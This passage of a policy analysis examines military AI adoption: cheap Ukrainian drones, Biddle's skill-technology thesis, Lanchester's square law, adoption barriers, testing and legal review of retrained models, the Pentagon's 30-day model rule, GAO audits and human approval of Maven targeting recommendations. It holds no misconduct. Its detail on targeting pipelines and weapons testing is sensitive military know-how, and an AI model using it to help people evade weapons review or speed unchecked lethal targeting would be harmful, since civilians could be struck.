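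The American Switchblade, a small drone that circles and then crashes into its target, costs roughly $100,000, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. According to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), limited early testing left the Switchblade unprepared for the jamming in Ukraine, and it underperformed. Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, wrote the study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. He also describes a growing number of Ukrainian drones that trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, which, unlike a radio link, cannot be jammed.

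Software can also perform worse at the front than in the laboratory. The best object-recognition programs do about 30% worse on the small computers a drone can carry than in their laboratory versions. Rushing a system into use makes such problems harder to discover. In the Second World War, the United States put the B-29 bomber into production before it had finished testing it, and lost more of the aircraft to engine problems than to enemy fire.

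A system that speeds up targeting can't help much if destroying the targets doesn't achieve the aim of the war. An official at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery said that computer vision had raised the number of targets analysts could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude to Maven had raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran. Steckler judges that they have nonetheless struggled to get favourable results from the bombing, and compares it to the huge number of sorties over Vietnam.

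### Skill and equipment in the Gulf War

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, has argued for about 30 years that military results depend heavily on force employment, meaning the tactics and methods with which an army uses its weapons. His best-known evidence is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. The coalition sent 795,000 troops and lost 240, a death rate less than a tenth of Israel's in its quick victory of 1967. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) looked closely at one battle and disputed the common view that the coalition's technology explained this result.

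On 26 February 1991, an American cavalry regiment advancing through a sandstorm met a brigade of Iraq's Republican Guard near a map line called 73 Easting. One troop, with nine tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles, hit 69 Iraqi armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. The whole regiment lost one vehicle to Iraqi fire. The American tanks had thermal sights that worked in the storm and guns that could kill from 3,000 metres.

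But the Iraqis had also made serious mistakes. They had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The sand made each position visible from far away and did not protect the tanks. Their forward posts gave no warning. During weeks of bombing, crews had learned to run from their tanks to shelters, so when the first shells landed, some apparently thought it was an air raid and left.

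Technology alone doesn't explain the result. US Marines attacked in 1960s tanks without thermal sights and lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, units with the modern tank almost always lost mock battles to a well-drilled opponent simulating the Iraqi tank. Skill alone doesn't explain the result either, because armies as clumsy as Iraq's had lost before without such lopsided casualties. When researchers simulated the Battle of 73 Easting with the same Iraqi mistakes but less advanced American equipment, American losses rose about tenfold.

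Biddle concluded that skill and technology multiply each other's effects. Advanced weapons do much more damage than old ones did to an enemy who makes mistakes, but they are far less effective against an enemy who digs in properly and posts a lookout. He thought an army should want both skill and technology, but that a government forced to choose should not let its soldiers become less skilled in order to buy newer weapons.

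Biddle found a similar pattern in Ukraine. In September 2022 Ukrainian forces retook more than 6,000 square kilometres around Kharkiv in under two weeks, while their offensive at Kherson made little progress for over a month. Both offensives faced modern precision weapons. According to *Ukraine and the Future of Offensive Maneuver* (Biddle, 2022), the outcomes differed because Russia had put its better units in deep, prepared positions at Kherson and left Kharkiv thinly defended.

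Daryl Press, another political scientist, replied to the Gulf War argument by claiming that either the coalition's technology or its skill would have been enough for a rout. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, answered that Press had not explained why losses were so much lower than in earlier one-sided victories, and doubted that he had explained even the one-sidedness. This is a good answer to the historical puzzle, but it is less useful to a defence minister, who would be satisfied with a one-sided victory like Israel's in 1967. If Press is right, a country with a large technological lead can win easily with mediocre training, at least against an army as weak as Iraq's.

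Owens (2006) raises another objection in *Transformation*, a mostly favourable review of Biddle's 2004 book *Military Power*. Military historians broadly agree that the German army was more skilled than its opponents in both world wars, yet it lost both, partly because the Allies had much more of everything. Biddle's theory may therefore explain battles better than long wars, in which a side with enough ordinary equipment can wear down a more skilled one.

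### How much quality makes up for numbers

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out a rule for this trade-off during the First World War. Suppose one side has *x* units, each of which destroys *p* enemy units an hour, and the other has *y* units, each of which destroys *q*. The first side then loses *qy* units an hour and the second loses *px*. Therefore *px*² and *qy*² shrink at the same rate, 2*pqxy*, and the difference between them stays constant. The side that starts with the larger value will have units left when the other has none.

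Under Lanchester's square law, a force's strength equals the quality of its units times the square of their number. The number is squared because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more targets.

A force of 100 units with a quality of 1 has a strength of 1 × 100², or 10,000. Fifty units of the same quality have a strength of 2,500, so each must be four times as good to match the hundred. If they are only twice as good, they have a strength of 5,000 and lose, and the larger side has about 71 units left.

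The rule puts expensive equipment at a large disadvantage. If a tank costs twice as much as its rival, the same budget buys half as many, so each has to be four times as good to match the rival force. If it costs ten times as much, each has to be 100 times as good.

Lanchester's square law assumes aimed fire, meaning that every unit can see the enemy, pick a live target and move on to another once it is dead. Gunners who shell a wood without seeing who is inside break this assumption, and extra soldiers in the wood give their shells more to hit. Strength is then quality times number, rather than quality times number squared, so 50 units need to be only twice as good to match 100.

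Real battles fit the square law poorly, since units hide, run out of ammunition, retreat or never find the enemy. At 73 Easting, 21 American vehicles fought 69 Iraqi ones. According to the law, the Americans would have needed to be about 11 times as good to achieve a draw, and they did far better than a draw. An analyst could make the equation fit afterwards by raising the number for American quality, but that number would reflect sand piles and empty tanks as much as American engineering.

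The law is also of little use for choosing directly between a Switchblade and a $1,000 drone. Taken literally, it would require the Switchblade to be 10,000 times as good, which is absurd, because such drones mostly attack vehicles and soldiers instead of each other, and each attacks only once. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, an article published by the US Army War College, uses Lanchester's equations, among other models, to explain how cheap computing has changed war more generally. Drones and sensors are now so widespread that troops must scatter, gather briefly to take an objective and scatter again. A scattered army can't fight with all its units at once, so it gains less from its numbers than the square law predicts.

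### What Ukraine's cheap drones show

Ukraine makes hundreds of thousands of drones a month and uses about 9,000 a day, according to Steckler. Tsiporah Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, estimates daily use at 10,000. Human pilots fly nearly all of them, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025. A soldier told Steckler that his unit was still standing only because of drone pilots.

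AI makes a difference when it is cheap enough to put on a drone that the army expects to lose. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a guidance module for $300. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found in a March 2025 report that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%.

As a rough illustration, 100 drones at $1,000 each cost as much as one Switchblade. If 15 of them reach their targets, the cost per arrival is about $6,700. Adding a $300 module to every drone raises the total to $130,000, but if 75 then arrive, the cost per arrival falls to about $1,700. The real gain is probably smaller, because a drone that reaches its target may not destroy it, and the report found that precision remained low. A Switchblade may also do things that a cheap drone can't. But in this case newer technology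 makes the cheap weapon a much better purchase, which supports the case for adopting AI quickly.

Ukraine also changes its equipment quickly. Testing and approving an unmanned system took one to two years before 2022 and can now take as little as two weeks. Asked about the danger of fielding equipment that fails, a soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That works when the equipment is cheap, a human is flying it and another model is available. It works less well for an air-defence network or a fully autonomous weapon, where the first failure could kill the people it was meant to protect.

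Speed matters because the enemy adapts too. The United States gave Ukraine HIMARS, a launcher for long-range guided rockets, in June 2022. By August 2023 the Russians were routinely jamming the rockets' GPS guidance, which made the rockets far less accurate, as Biddle wrote in Military Times' *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023).

Biddle argued in that article that the war had been closer to evolution than revolution. Russia and Ukraine had each lost over half their tanks in a year and a half, but in 1943 alone Germany lost 113% of the tanks it had at the start of the year, and few people called the tank obsolete then. He estimated that Ukrainian artillery, helped by drones, caused about eight casualties per 100 rounds, compared with three in the Second World War and two in the First. He saw this as continuing a slow, steady rise. The estimate relies on Ukraine's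 own count of Russian casualties and an assumption about the share caused by artillery.

It also predates much of the growth in drones. By 2026 the analyst Michael O'Hanlon was describing a revolution in the "close fight", in which mass-produced drones had replaced artillery and almost nothing could move unseen along a 600-mile front, according to Defense.info's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force*. A Carnegie Endowment paper published in April 2026 argued that the changes in Ukraine, taken together, do amount to a revolution in military affairs, meaning a structural shift in warfare. Biddle's casualty figures can no longer settle the question, though his point that armies adapt still looks right. A Hoover Institution analysis found drones less useful for taking and holding ground, and concluded that armies still need armoured vehicles, protection against drones and control of the air.

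Other countries would also find Ukraine's methods expensive to copy. One Ukrainian manufacturer pays its average worker $500 a month, about a tenth of what a comparable American earns. Both Ukraine and Russia use cheap Chinese components that American rules bar from American weapons, and one manufacturer said building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive." Ukraine's European allies also help pay for its drones, according to Small Wars Journal.

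Some jobs still need sophisticated equipment. A $1,000 quadcopter can't shoot down a ballistic missile, and Ukraine fires thousands of air-defence missiles a year alongside its drones. THAAD, an American system for intercepting ballistic missiles, now helps protect American and partner forces in the Middle East. The Army awarded the contract for it in 1992 and first fielded it in 2008, after years of failed tests that its manufacturer blamed on rushed development and poor quality control. If Biddle is right about the Iraqi mistakes, advanced aircraft and thermal sights were probably decisive in keeping coalition losses so low in the Gulf War. It is harder to name a sophisticated system that has decided the course of the war in Ukraine.

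### Armies that can pay but can't change

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Michael Horowitz (2010) argues that to benefit from an innovation, a military needs both the money to buy or build the technology and the organisational capacity to change how it recruits, trains and operates. Under this "adoption-capacity theory", an expensive innovation that fits existing habits will spread among rich countries, while a cheap but disruptive innovation may suit a small, flexible force better than a large, established one.

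The US Army's experience with the Shadow drone fits the theory well, although the example comes from Steckler, who served in one of the units involved. In 2006 in Iraq, an Army task force paired drones with Apache helicopters and kept changing its equipment and methods as it learned. A.T. Ball, who commanded the aviation brigade involved, said the share of successful missions rose from 80% to as much as 95%. From 2014, the Army paired Apaches with the Shadow, an ageing surveillance drone, as a stopgap while it gave up its old scout helicopters. It treated the drone as an extra pair of eyes for helicopter pilots.

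The Shadow drone took too long to launch, couldn't fly in weather that an Apache helicopter could handle, and gave busy pilots one more screen to monitor. Some units left theirs behind when they went to war. The Army kept the program going until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, partly because officers who reported success got promoted and those who saw problems had few ways to report them. In 2021, the Army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, in part for its commitment to the idea.

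Horowitz's historical cases range from aircraft carriers to suicide bombing. Suicide bombing is a useful test because it costs little, so organisation should explain most of the difference between groups that adopt it and groups that don't. Horowitz used a group's age to measure how rigid it was, but critics writing for H-Diplo, a scholarly forum, replied that size is a better measure. The dispute shows why the theory is hard to apply reliably to armies today. Organisational capacity, unlike money, has no agreed measure, so it is tempting to conclude that an army lacked it because the army failed.

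Steckler breaks the problem into eight barriers, using autonomous drones as his example. He asks what would happen to each barrier if the United States were in a total war with an equally powerful country.

| Barrier | Example | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones can't carry the computers and batteries that full autonomy needs | More money helps, but the hardest problems may remain |
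| Culture | The Army treated drones as helpers for helicopter pilots | Resistance fades after early losses |
| Bureaucracy | Two separate offices managed the Switchblade purchase | Approvals speed up |
| Politics | Congress blocked the retirement of an old surveillance drone | Most resistance disappears |
| Industry | American drones depend on Chinese batteries and rare earths | Shortages last for years |
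| Testing | A Navy drone helicopter first flew in 2013 but got clearance only in 2019 | Trials shorten, but commanders still want a minimum of safety |
| Integration | Units receive drones without guidance on how to fight with them | Still complex, however urgent the need |
| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to strike | Some steps speed up, but people still approve the use of force |

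Replicator, a program the Biden administration launched in 2023 to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, faced several of these barriers. By its deadline in August 2025, it had delivered only hundreds of drones, most of them Switchblades. Officials who worked on it blamed slow contracting rules and a selection committee that may have lacked technical expertise. The program also came with no changes to doctrine or organisation, so units got the drones without being told how to use them.

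Steckler's evidence comes from interviews, his own service and a handful of programs, and other programs might look better. He describes one himself. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for a cheap attack drone copied from an Iranian design, and American forces were using it in combat less than a year later. He would modernise testing and oversight rather than eliminate them.

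Some well-meant reforms may slow adoption. In August 2025, Horowitz and a co-author warned in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* that moving the Pentagon's AI office into its research branch would signal to the armed forces that AI wasn't ready for use. Officials said the move would add no layers of review.

### Akashteer

An army can also field a system before it has worked out how to use it. In *AI on the Frontline*, a memo for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Cornell political scientist Sarah Kreps (2025) writes that India deployed Akashteer, an AI-powered air-defence network, in 2024 before it had fully codified its procedures. She writes that this gave India a short-term advantage, but its doctrine lagged behind. She doesn't say how large the advantage was or describe any resulting accident, so the case is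 a warning about a risk more than evidence of harm.

Kreps imagines two allied teams that receive the same surveillance feed. One fires as soon as the software recommends it, while the other waits for a person to review the recommendation, so the two teams waste fuel and may miss the target. NATO officials have acknowledged to her that member states already apply different confidence thresholds to their AI systems. In air defence, such a disagreement could determine whether a battery shoots at a friendly aircraft.

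Ukraine's Delta, a system that combines drone, satellite and sensor data for commanders, changed faster than any manual could be revised. Its developers sent updates within days to units that were fighting. Daily combat showed Ukraine which changes worked, while India was not at war in 2024 and had to find out in other ways.

### What "best" should mean to a buyer

The best system for a buyer is the one most likely to do a particular job when used by its actual operators against an enemy trying to defeat it, as often as the war requires and within the budget. Peak performance matters only to the extent that ordinary users can achieve it despite jamming and bad weather.

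In the first phase of its Drone Dominance competition, with over $1 billion in contracts at stake, the Pentagon judged drones partly on ease of use and speed of production. A fibre-optic drone from the Ukrainian company SkyFall and a British partner won with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up.

Hegseth's rule that suppliers must deliver their newest AI models within 30 days of release is based on how new a model is, which doesn't show how well it does a military job. The rule is still sensible if it only gives the department an early chance to try each model, but it becomes a problem if units have to switch before anyone has compared the new model with the old one on the work those units do.

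The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) warns against expecting either too much or too little from AI. It recommends that the Pentagon introduce systems in phases and build its own team to check suppliers' claims. It also argues that some critics exaggerate the dangers. In the report's experiments, telling a language model to be cautious or to consider de-escalation made it significantly less likely to recommend escalation in simulated crises. A buyer who tested a model only without such instructions might reject something useful.

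The newest model meets the standard most easily in office work. Staff can give the old and new versions the same reports to summarise, compare the results in an afternoon and switch back if the new one is worse. A new guidance module for a cheap drone can also meet it quickly, provided someone flies it against the jamming the enemy is using that month.

Targeting software needs a larger improvement to justify a change. Analysts who have used one version for a year may know that it confuses certain trucks with rocket launchers, and some of that knowledge stops being useful when a new version makes different mistakes. A model that scores slightly better on average could therefore make them worse at their job for a while. Switching may still be worthwhile if the enemy has learned to fool the old version, but a headquarters whose software still works has much less reason to switch quickly.

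## Testing and legal review when the software keeps changing

A headquarters can't judge whether to switch to a new version of its targeting software until testers have found out what the new version gets wrong. The lawyers and senior officials who approve weapons also depend on the testers' findings. The procedures for testing and approval suit equipment that stays the same for years, but an AI supplier may replace its product every few weeks.

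### From the test range to the front

Before the self-targeting drone reaches a unit, its manufacturer and the army's engineers put it through developmental testing to see whether it meets its specification. They might check that it flies for 40 minutes and recognises a tank from 500 metres. They keep the conditions simple so that when the drone fails they can find the cause.

Operational testing is messier, with soldiers from an ordinary unit flying the drone at night and in the rain while another team jams it, hides tanks under branches and parks ambulances among the trucks. In the United States, each service has an agency that runs these trials. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone outside the services would judge the results. The director approves the test plans for the largest programs and reports to the secretary and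 to Congress. The law generally bars a major weapon program from full production until the tests are complete and the director has reported. Officials can still go ahead after a bad report, but the failures will be on record.

The lawyers need those results too. Under Article 36 or its American equivalent, they determine whether international law would prohibit using a new weapon in some or all circumstances. They check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target without hitting civilians indiscriminately. The last check is easy for a rifle, but for the drone it depends on how often the software mistakes an ambulance for an army truck, so the lawyers need an error rate. They can approve the drone with conditions, such as allowing its use on open roads but not in towns. Their approval covers only the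 weapon's expected use, and a commander must still decide whether each attack is lawful.

Senior officials then authorise the drone under Directive 3000.09, and others accept its safety and cybersecurity risks. After that, someone should keep monitoring its performance. In its April 2026 report on AI purchases, GAO listed continuous monitoring as one of four phases in the life of an AI system, along with design, development and deployment, and noted that the phases often repeat. If monitoring shows that the drone has begun to miss its targets, engineers retrain it and the testers have to start again.

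### Why a learned model is harder to certify

A tester can fire 200 shells from a batch, count the duds and learn a good deal about the rest, because the factory made them all the same way. A learned model's errors depend much more on the images it is given. Suppose testers show the drone's software 1,000 vehicles, 900 in summer and 100 in snow. It identifies 98% of the summer vehicles and 60% of the snowy ones, for an overall score of 94%. If an army then uses the software in a snowy winter, it will get 40% of vehicles wrong.

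GAO advises that the data for testing a model should be representative and plentiful enough to give statistically relevant results. A company testing software that sorts invoices can take such data from its own files. It is harder for an army, which would need images from a future war against an enemy who will disguise its vehicles once it learns how the software identifies them.

Rare failures take a lot of testing to rule out. If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, testers need about 299 trials without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05. For a rate below 0.1%, they need about 3,000. They need to repeat this for each set of conditions that might matter, such as snow, smoke or jamming. Strictly speaking, the results apply only to the version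 tested, so testers would have to run all the trials again after each update.

When a programmer changes a line of ordinary software, colleagues can read it and trace which functions it affects, so testers can often avoid starting again. Retraining a model may change millions of internal values at once, and no one can tell by reading them how its behaviour will differ. Suppose the old version identified 900 of 1,000 vehicles correctly and the new one identifies 920. Although the new version is more accurate overall, it may have fixed 60 old mistakes and introduced 40 new ones, all of which could involve ambulances.

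*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) lists further difficulties. A model's behaviour may vary across inputs and operating conditions, so nobody can test it exhaustively. Developers often build on models and data from other companies, which can carry hidden weaknesses into the finished product. A model can also perform worse without any update, because the places and missions it is used in have changed.

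A legal review goes out of date for the same reasons. The lawyers approved the drone based on one version's error rate, and an update can trigger the retesting rule in Directive 3000.09. But someone has to decide whether an update is large enough to count, and an official whose program is behind schedule will be tempted to decide that it isn't. General-purpose models are even harder to review, because the same model can summarise supply reports and rank targets, which leaves lawyers with no single expected use to assess. Lawyers can also reasonably disagree about whether software that only recommends targets needs a weapons review.

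Buyers may not know what they are testing. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports an Air Force complaint, made in response to a GAO survey, that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics.

### Thirty days from release

Hegseth's January 2026 rule requires the department to be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. A unit could keep its old version, since the rule requires only the ability to deploy new ones. But program managers have a reason to switch because funding is tied to use.

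A deadline makes sense for office software. Suppliers release new models several times a year, and if a ministry takes 18 months to approve one, its staff will be using a product that others have already replaced. Some will be tempted to paste documents into a public chatbot instead.

For more dangerous uses, 30 days is very short. In that time officials have to get the model onto classified networks and approve its security, and testers have to do whatever testing they can. An enemy can also start looking for the model's weaknesses on the day it is publicly released.

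Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board, which meets every month, can waive only requirements that are not in statute. It can't waive the law on operational testing of major weapons. But Directive 3000.09 and the six Responsible AI tenets are the department's own policy, and the American legal weapons review seems to be as well. On a literal reading, the board could therefore let a weapon skip that review, though there is no public sign that it has done so. Skipping the review wouldn't make an unlawful weapon lawful, because the laws of war bind American forces whether or not anyone reviews their weapons.

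Some of the requirements should probably go. If two offices each spend six weeks checking the same software for the same security flaw, soldiers gain nothing from the second check, and a board that can see both offices can drop one of the checks. The board will find it harder to judge whether to waive a trial, because the officials asking for the waiver can say exactly how many weeks it would save, but no one knows what the trial would have found.

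### A smaller test office

Hegseth had already cut the office best placed to object, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. In May 2025 he ordered it to shrink from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive) and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of good equipment to the troops. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

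The services' own test agencies still run most of the trials, so halving the director's office does not halve the number of tests. But the services want their weapons to pass, and a smaller office leaves fewer people outside the services to read test plans and point out omissions, such as a drone trial that doesn't include jamming. There seems to be no public estimate of how much longer AI reviews now take, or of how many the office has dropped.

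### How long a model serves before its review is complete

A long review can leave soldiers using an unreviewed model for most or all of its service. Suppose that units start using each model on the day of its release and replace it 30 days later, and that a full review takes *T* days from release. If *T* is below 30, soldiers use the model without a completed review for the first *T* days, and the reviewed share of its service is (30 − *T*)/30. If *T* is 30 or more, the reviewed share is zero.

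If soldiers use a model for 30 days and its review starts on the first day, a 20-day review leaves 10 days of reviewed use, or one third of the model's service. A 45-day review ends 15 days after soldiers have stopped using the model, so its entire service comes before the review is complete. Modest delays can therefore greatly reduce the reviewed share. If a staff shortage stretches a 15-day review to 30 days, that share falls from half to zero.

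Replacing models less often has the opposite effect. If units keep each model for *R* days, the reviewed share is (*R* − *T*)/*R*.

| Length of review | Replaced every 30 days | Replaced every 90 days | Replaced every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 83% | 94% | 99% |
| 20 days | 33% | 78% | 95% |
| 45 days | 0% | 50% | 88% |
| 90 days | 0% | 0% | 75% |

The 30-day column is a worst case, because units may skip some releases, and a 45-day review ends 15 days after release if the supplier gives testers access a month early. Even a late review has some value, because the supplier's next model may have the same faults.

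The ministry could instead hold each model back until its review is complete. Soldiers would then use only reviewed models, but if a review takes *T* days, each model would be between *T* and *T* + 30 days old while in service, instead of between 0 and 30. With a 45-day review, soldiers would always be at least one release behind. The ministry would also need two review teams, because each new model would arrive before the review of the last one was finished. The delay would hardly affect clerks using a chatbot, but it would matter to soldiers whose drones had stopped working because the enemy changed its jamming.

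Incremental testing solves part of this problem. Testers review one version fully, then check only what each update might have changed. They keep a large collection of past cases, including every case in which the software mistook an ambulance for a truck, and test each new version on it.

Suppose the full review takes 45 days and each later check takes five. The reviewers finish with the first version on day 45, when the second has already been in use for 15 days. They finish checking the second on day 50, 10 days before the third replaces it. The third version arrives on day 60 and passes its check on day 65. From then on, each version has a completed check for 25 of its 30 days in service, or about 83% of the time.

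But a five-day check covers much less than a 45-day review. Stored cases reveal old mistakes that have come back, but rarely reveal mistakes nobody has yet thought of. Also, if testers allow each update to do up to one percentage point worse than its predecessor, the software could be 12 points worse after 12 updates without failing any check. They can prevent this by also comparing each version with the original and periodically repeating the full review. If the supplier sends an entirely new model instead of an adjusted one, testers can't assume that any part of the old review still applies. The 30-day rule is about new models, so this will often happen.

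### What the software pathway leaves to the program office

Most of the Pentagon's custom AI software goes through the Software Acquisition Pathway, a set of procedures introduced in 2020 to replace methods better suited to ships and aircraft than to software. In the planning phase, a program office writes strategies for acquisition, testing, cybersecurity and support. In the execution phase, it releases a first usable version and then improves it in short cycles. The pathway also relies on continuous authority to operate, a standing security approval that lets a program release updates without seeking permission each time. This approval concerns protection against hacking, so it does not show that the software can correctly identify objects such as ambulances.

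Lugo and Davis, two researchers at Purdue University, examined whether this pathway works for AI. They broke a hypothetical AI program and a hypothetical conventional software program into steps, and followed both through the documents and decisions of the planning phase. At each step they recorded whether the official guidance gave explicit, partial or no support for what an AI program needs.

The pathway did well on delivering software in pieces and on general cybersecurity. Its instructions were weaker, and sometimes missing, for managing training data, tracing how a model was developed, deciding when to retrain it and responding as its performance declines. Some of the missing instructions, such as the controls on human oversight, are spread across supplemental documents and are not part of the standard paperwork and reviews through which an office runs its program. An office could apparently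 complete that paperwork without a dedicated review of whether a person could step in and stop the system. Directive 3000.09 would still apply if the software controlled an autonomous weapon, but not if it only drew up a list of targets.

The study examined documents as they stood in November 2025 and did not follow a real program. A conscientious manager may well look up the supplements and do everything they recommend, but the study's criticism is that this depends on the manager, because offices are left to interpret the guidance themselves. The study lists 20 documents that a program office may have to consult, all but one of them from the department or the armed services. The Barrier Removal Board could waive any requirement not backed by a statute. Lugo and Davis would keep the pathway, add a branch for AI, and write the missing controls into the standard documents.

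### The October 2026 audit

On 14 October 2026, GAO published a broader examination of the Pentagon's safeguards. The Senate Armed Services Committee had asked for it two years earlier, in its report on the defence policy bill for fiscal 2025. The auditors reviewed the department's guidance, interviewed officials and surveyed 10 components, including the four largest services, Cyber Command and two intelligence agencies. Each component answered questions about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which carries out a series of steps by itself.

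The ten projects are a small part of the 378 that officials had counted across the department by February 2026, and officials thought the true figure was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). GAO warned that its sample could not show how common any problem was. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before Hegseth's memorandum, so it can't show the effect of his orders.

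Six of the 10 officials said their teams had identified risks in using their system in real operations. The other four said their teams had not, which could mean that their systems are harmless or that the teams had not looked for risks. Four of the 10 said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. GAO's Alissa Czyz told NPR, in an article carried by KJZZ, that some of the projects were at an early stage. An official with only a prototype might reasonably not know yet who will monitor the finished product. But requirements are set at the beginning of a project, so an early stage is a weaker reason for leaving the tenets out of them.

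The survey also found that every component had taken at least one step towards governing its project. Nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to, and seven said monitoring would take place.

Progress at headquarters was worse. By April 2026, almost four years into its 2022 Responsible AI strategy, the department had not completed 29 of the strategy's 64 lines of effort (45%), Military Times reported. That count gives every effort equal weight, though, and GAO was told that one of the first to be finished was naming people to lead the others.

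The division responsible for the work had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while the Pentagon's AI office reorganised after its move into the research branch. The Responsible AI Working Council, where the components are supposed to solve shared problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including guidance on generative AI. Four components told GAO that they had difficulties during those months that the council could have helped with. The lapse began before Hegseth took office, so his push for speed can't fully explain it.

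GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter defining its responsibilities and meeting schedule, and that it address the staff shortage. The department agreed to both by email. A GAO representative told NPR, in the same KJZZ article, that the department had done neither by 22 October, but it had had only eight days to write a charter and hire seven people.

Programs may also fail to learn from one another's tests. GAO's April report examined 13 AI purchases by four agencies, including four purchases by the Pentagon. None of the agencies required officials to record lessons systematically, including lessons about what testing to demand in a contract. If one program discovers that a supplier's model fails in snow, another may buy the same model without hearing about it. The Pentagon agreed to change its policy.

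### Obsolete tools and testing in the field

Hegseth sees much of this process as the problem. In a speech at SpaceX in January 2026, he called it unacceptable that the department works on "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years", as quoted by KJZZ. The enemy may have learned to defeat equipment that passed every test two years ago. A model left unchanged since spring may also be making more mistakes by winter, because the landscape and the enemy have changed, so an update that has had only a short test could be the safer choice.

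According to GAO, the Pentagon's 2022 strategy similarly presented Responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption by giving people enough trust in a system to use it. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", because good testing shows users what a system can and can't do. If he is right, a division with three employees is also a problem for people who want faster adoption.

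Supporters of early fielding can also point out that software is used more often in the field than in testing. A test team may need months to run 3,000 realistic trials, but an army that uses its software 1,000 times a day will reach that number in three days. This is a very good way to find errors in a program that sorts supply requests, because someone who receives the wrong items will notice and report it.

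With weapons, the same 3,000 uses do much more harm. If the software picks the wrong target 1% of the time, the army will have attacked about 30 wrong targets to learn this, and it may not even learn it. From the air, a burned-out delivery van can look much like a burned-out military truck, so the operator may record a success. The operator also won't hear about a rocket launcher that the software failed to notice. Field use works as a test only if someone later checks what was really there.

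## Human approval of strikes recommended by machines

If testers haven't found a model's errors before units start using it, the person who approves each strike may be the last one able to catch them. Officials often cite this person as the reason a decision-support system needs less scrutiny than an autonomous weapon. But the approver can't catch an error without the time and information to notice it.

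### From sensor data to a strike order

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, the software most users work with when they use Maven. Palantir built much of it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (CSIS) and *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describe how a target moves through the system.

Satellites, drones, radars and intercepted signals supply the data. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the images and label anything that looks like a target, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. Staff then work out exactly where the object is, whether they may lawfully attack it and how urgent the target is. Another algorithm ranks the aircraft or launchers that could hit it by distance, fuel and time to strike. A strike request then goes up the chain of command.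 Once someone approves it, a user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result.

Large language models, added more recently, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest what the enemy intends or what to do next.

Analysts used to spend much of the time saved on clerical work. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Maven, said they had spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. In exercises, a cell of about 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. An analyst who no longer has to copy coordinates between eight or nine systems could spend longer looking at each picture.

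Commanders can also use the saved time to attack more targets. According to Probasco, Army leaders hope that units will make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to attack or dismiss. If a 20-person cell made them all, with one person per decision and no other duties, each decision would get 72 seconds. CSIS concluded that Maven can speed up targeting without making the analysis less rigorous. That may be true, but CSIS relied partly on Palantir documents and gave no error rates.

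### What an approver needs in order to disagree

The approver sees a map, a labelled object, some imagery and a proposed weapon. Other people and programs have already filtered the information. Annett and Giordano (2026) argued in *Losing the Loop* that software that ranks and frames information narrows human judgment, even though the person keeps the authority to decide. If the screen shows the top ten of 50 possible targets, the approver can reject any of the ten but can't see whether the eleventh is more dangerous.

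Suppose the screen shows a building labelled as a barracks, with a sharp photograph taken that morning that shows only the roof. To question the label, the approver would have to know who last checked it, when and on what evidence. They would also need information that the software hadn't used, perhaps from a colleague who can search local websites or a drone that can film who goes in. Knowing how often the software had been wrong about similar buildings would also help.

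The approver must also be free to reject a strike because of doubt. Someone who has only the software's evidence can rarely prove that a building is harmless, so a headquarters that demands such proof before cancelling a strike has effectively removed the veto.

### How much time each recommendation gets

Checking recommendations takes time. In a hypothetical unit, ten reviewers work an eight-hour shift without breaks, which gives them 288,000 seconds in total. Each recommendation goes to one reviewer, and 10% of the recommendations are wrong.

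| | 1,000 recommendations | 10,000 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each | 288 seconds | about 29 seconds |
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 1,000 |
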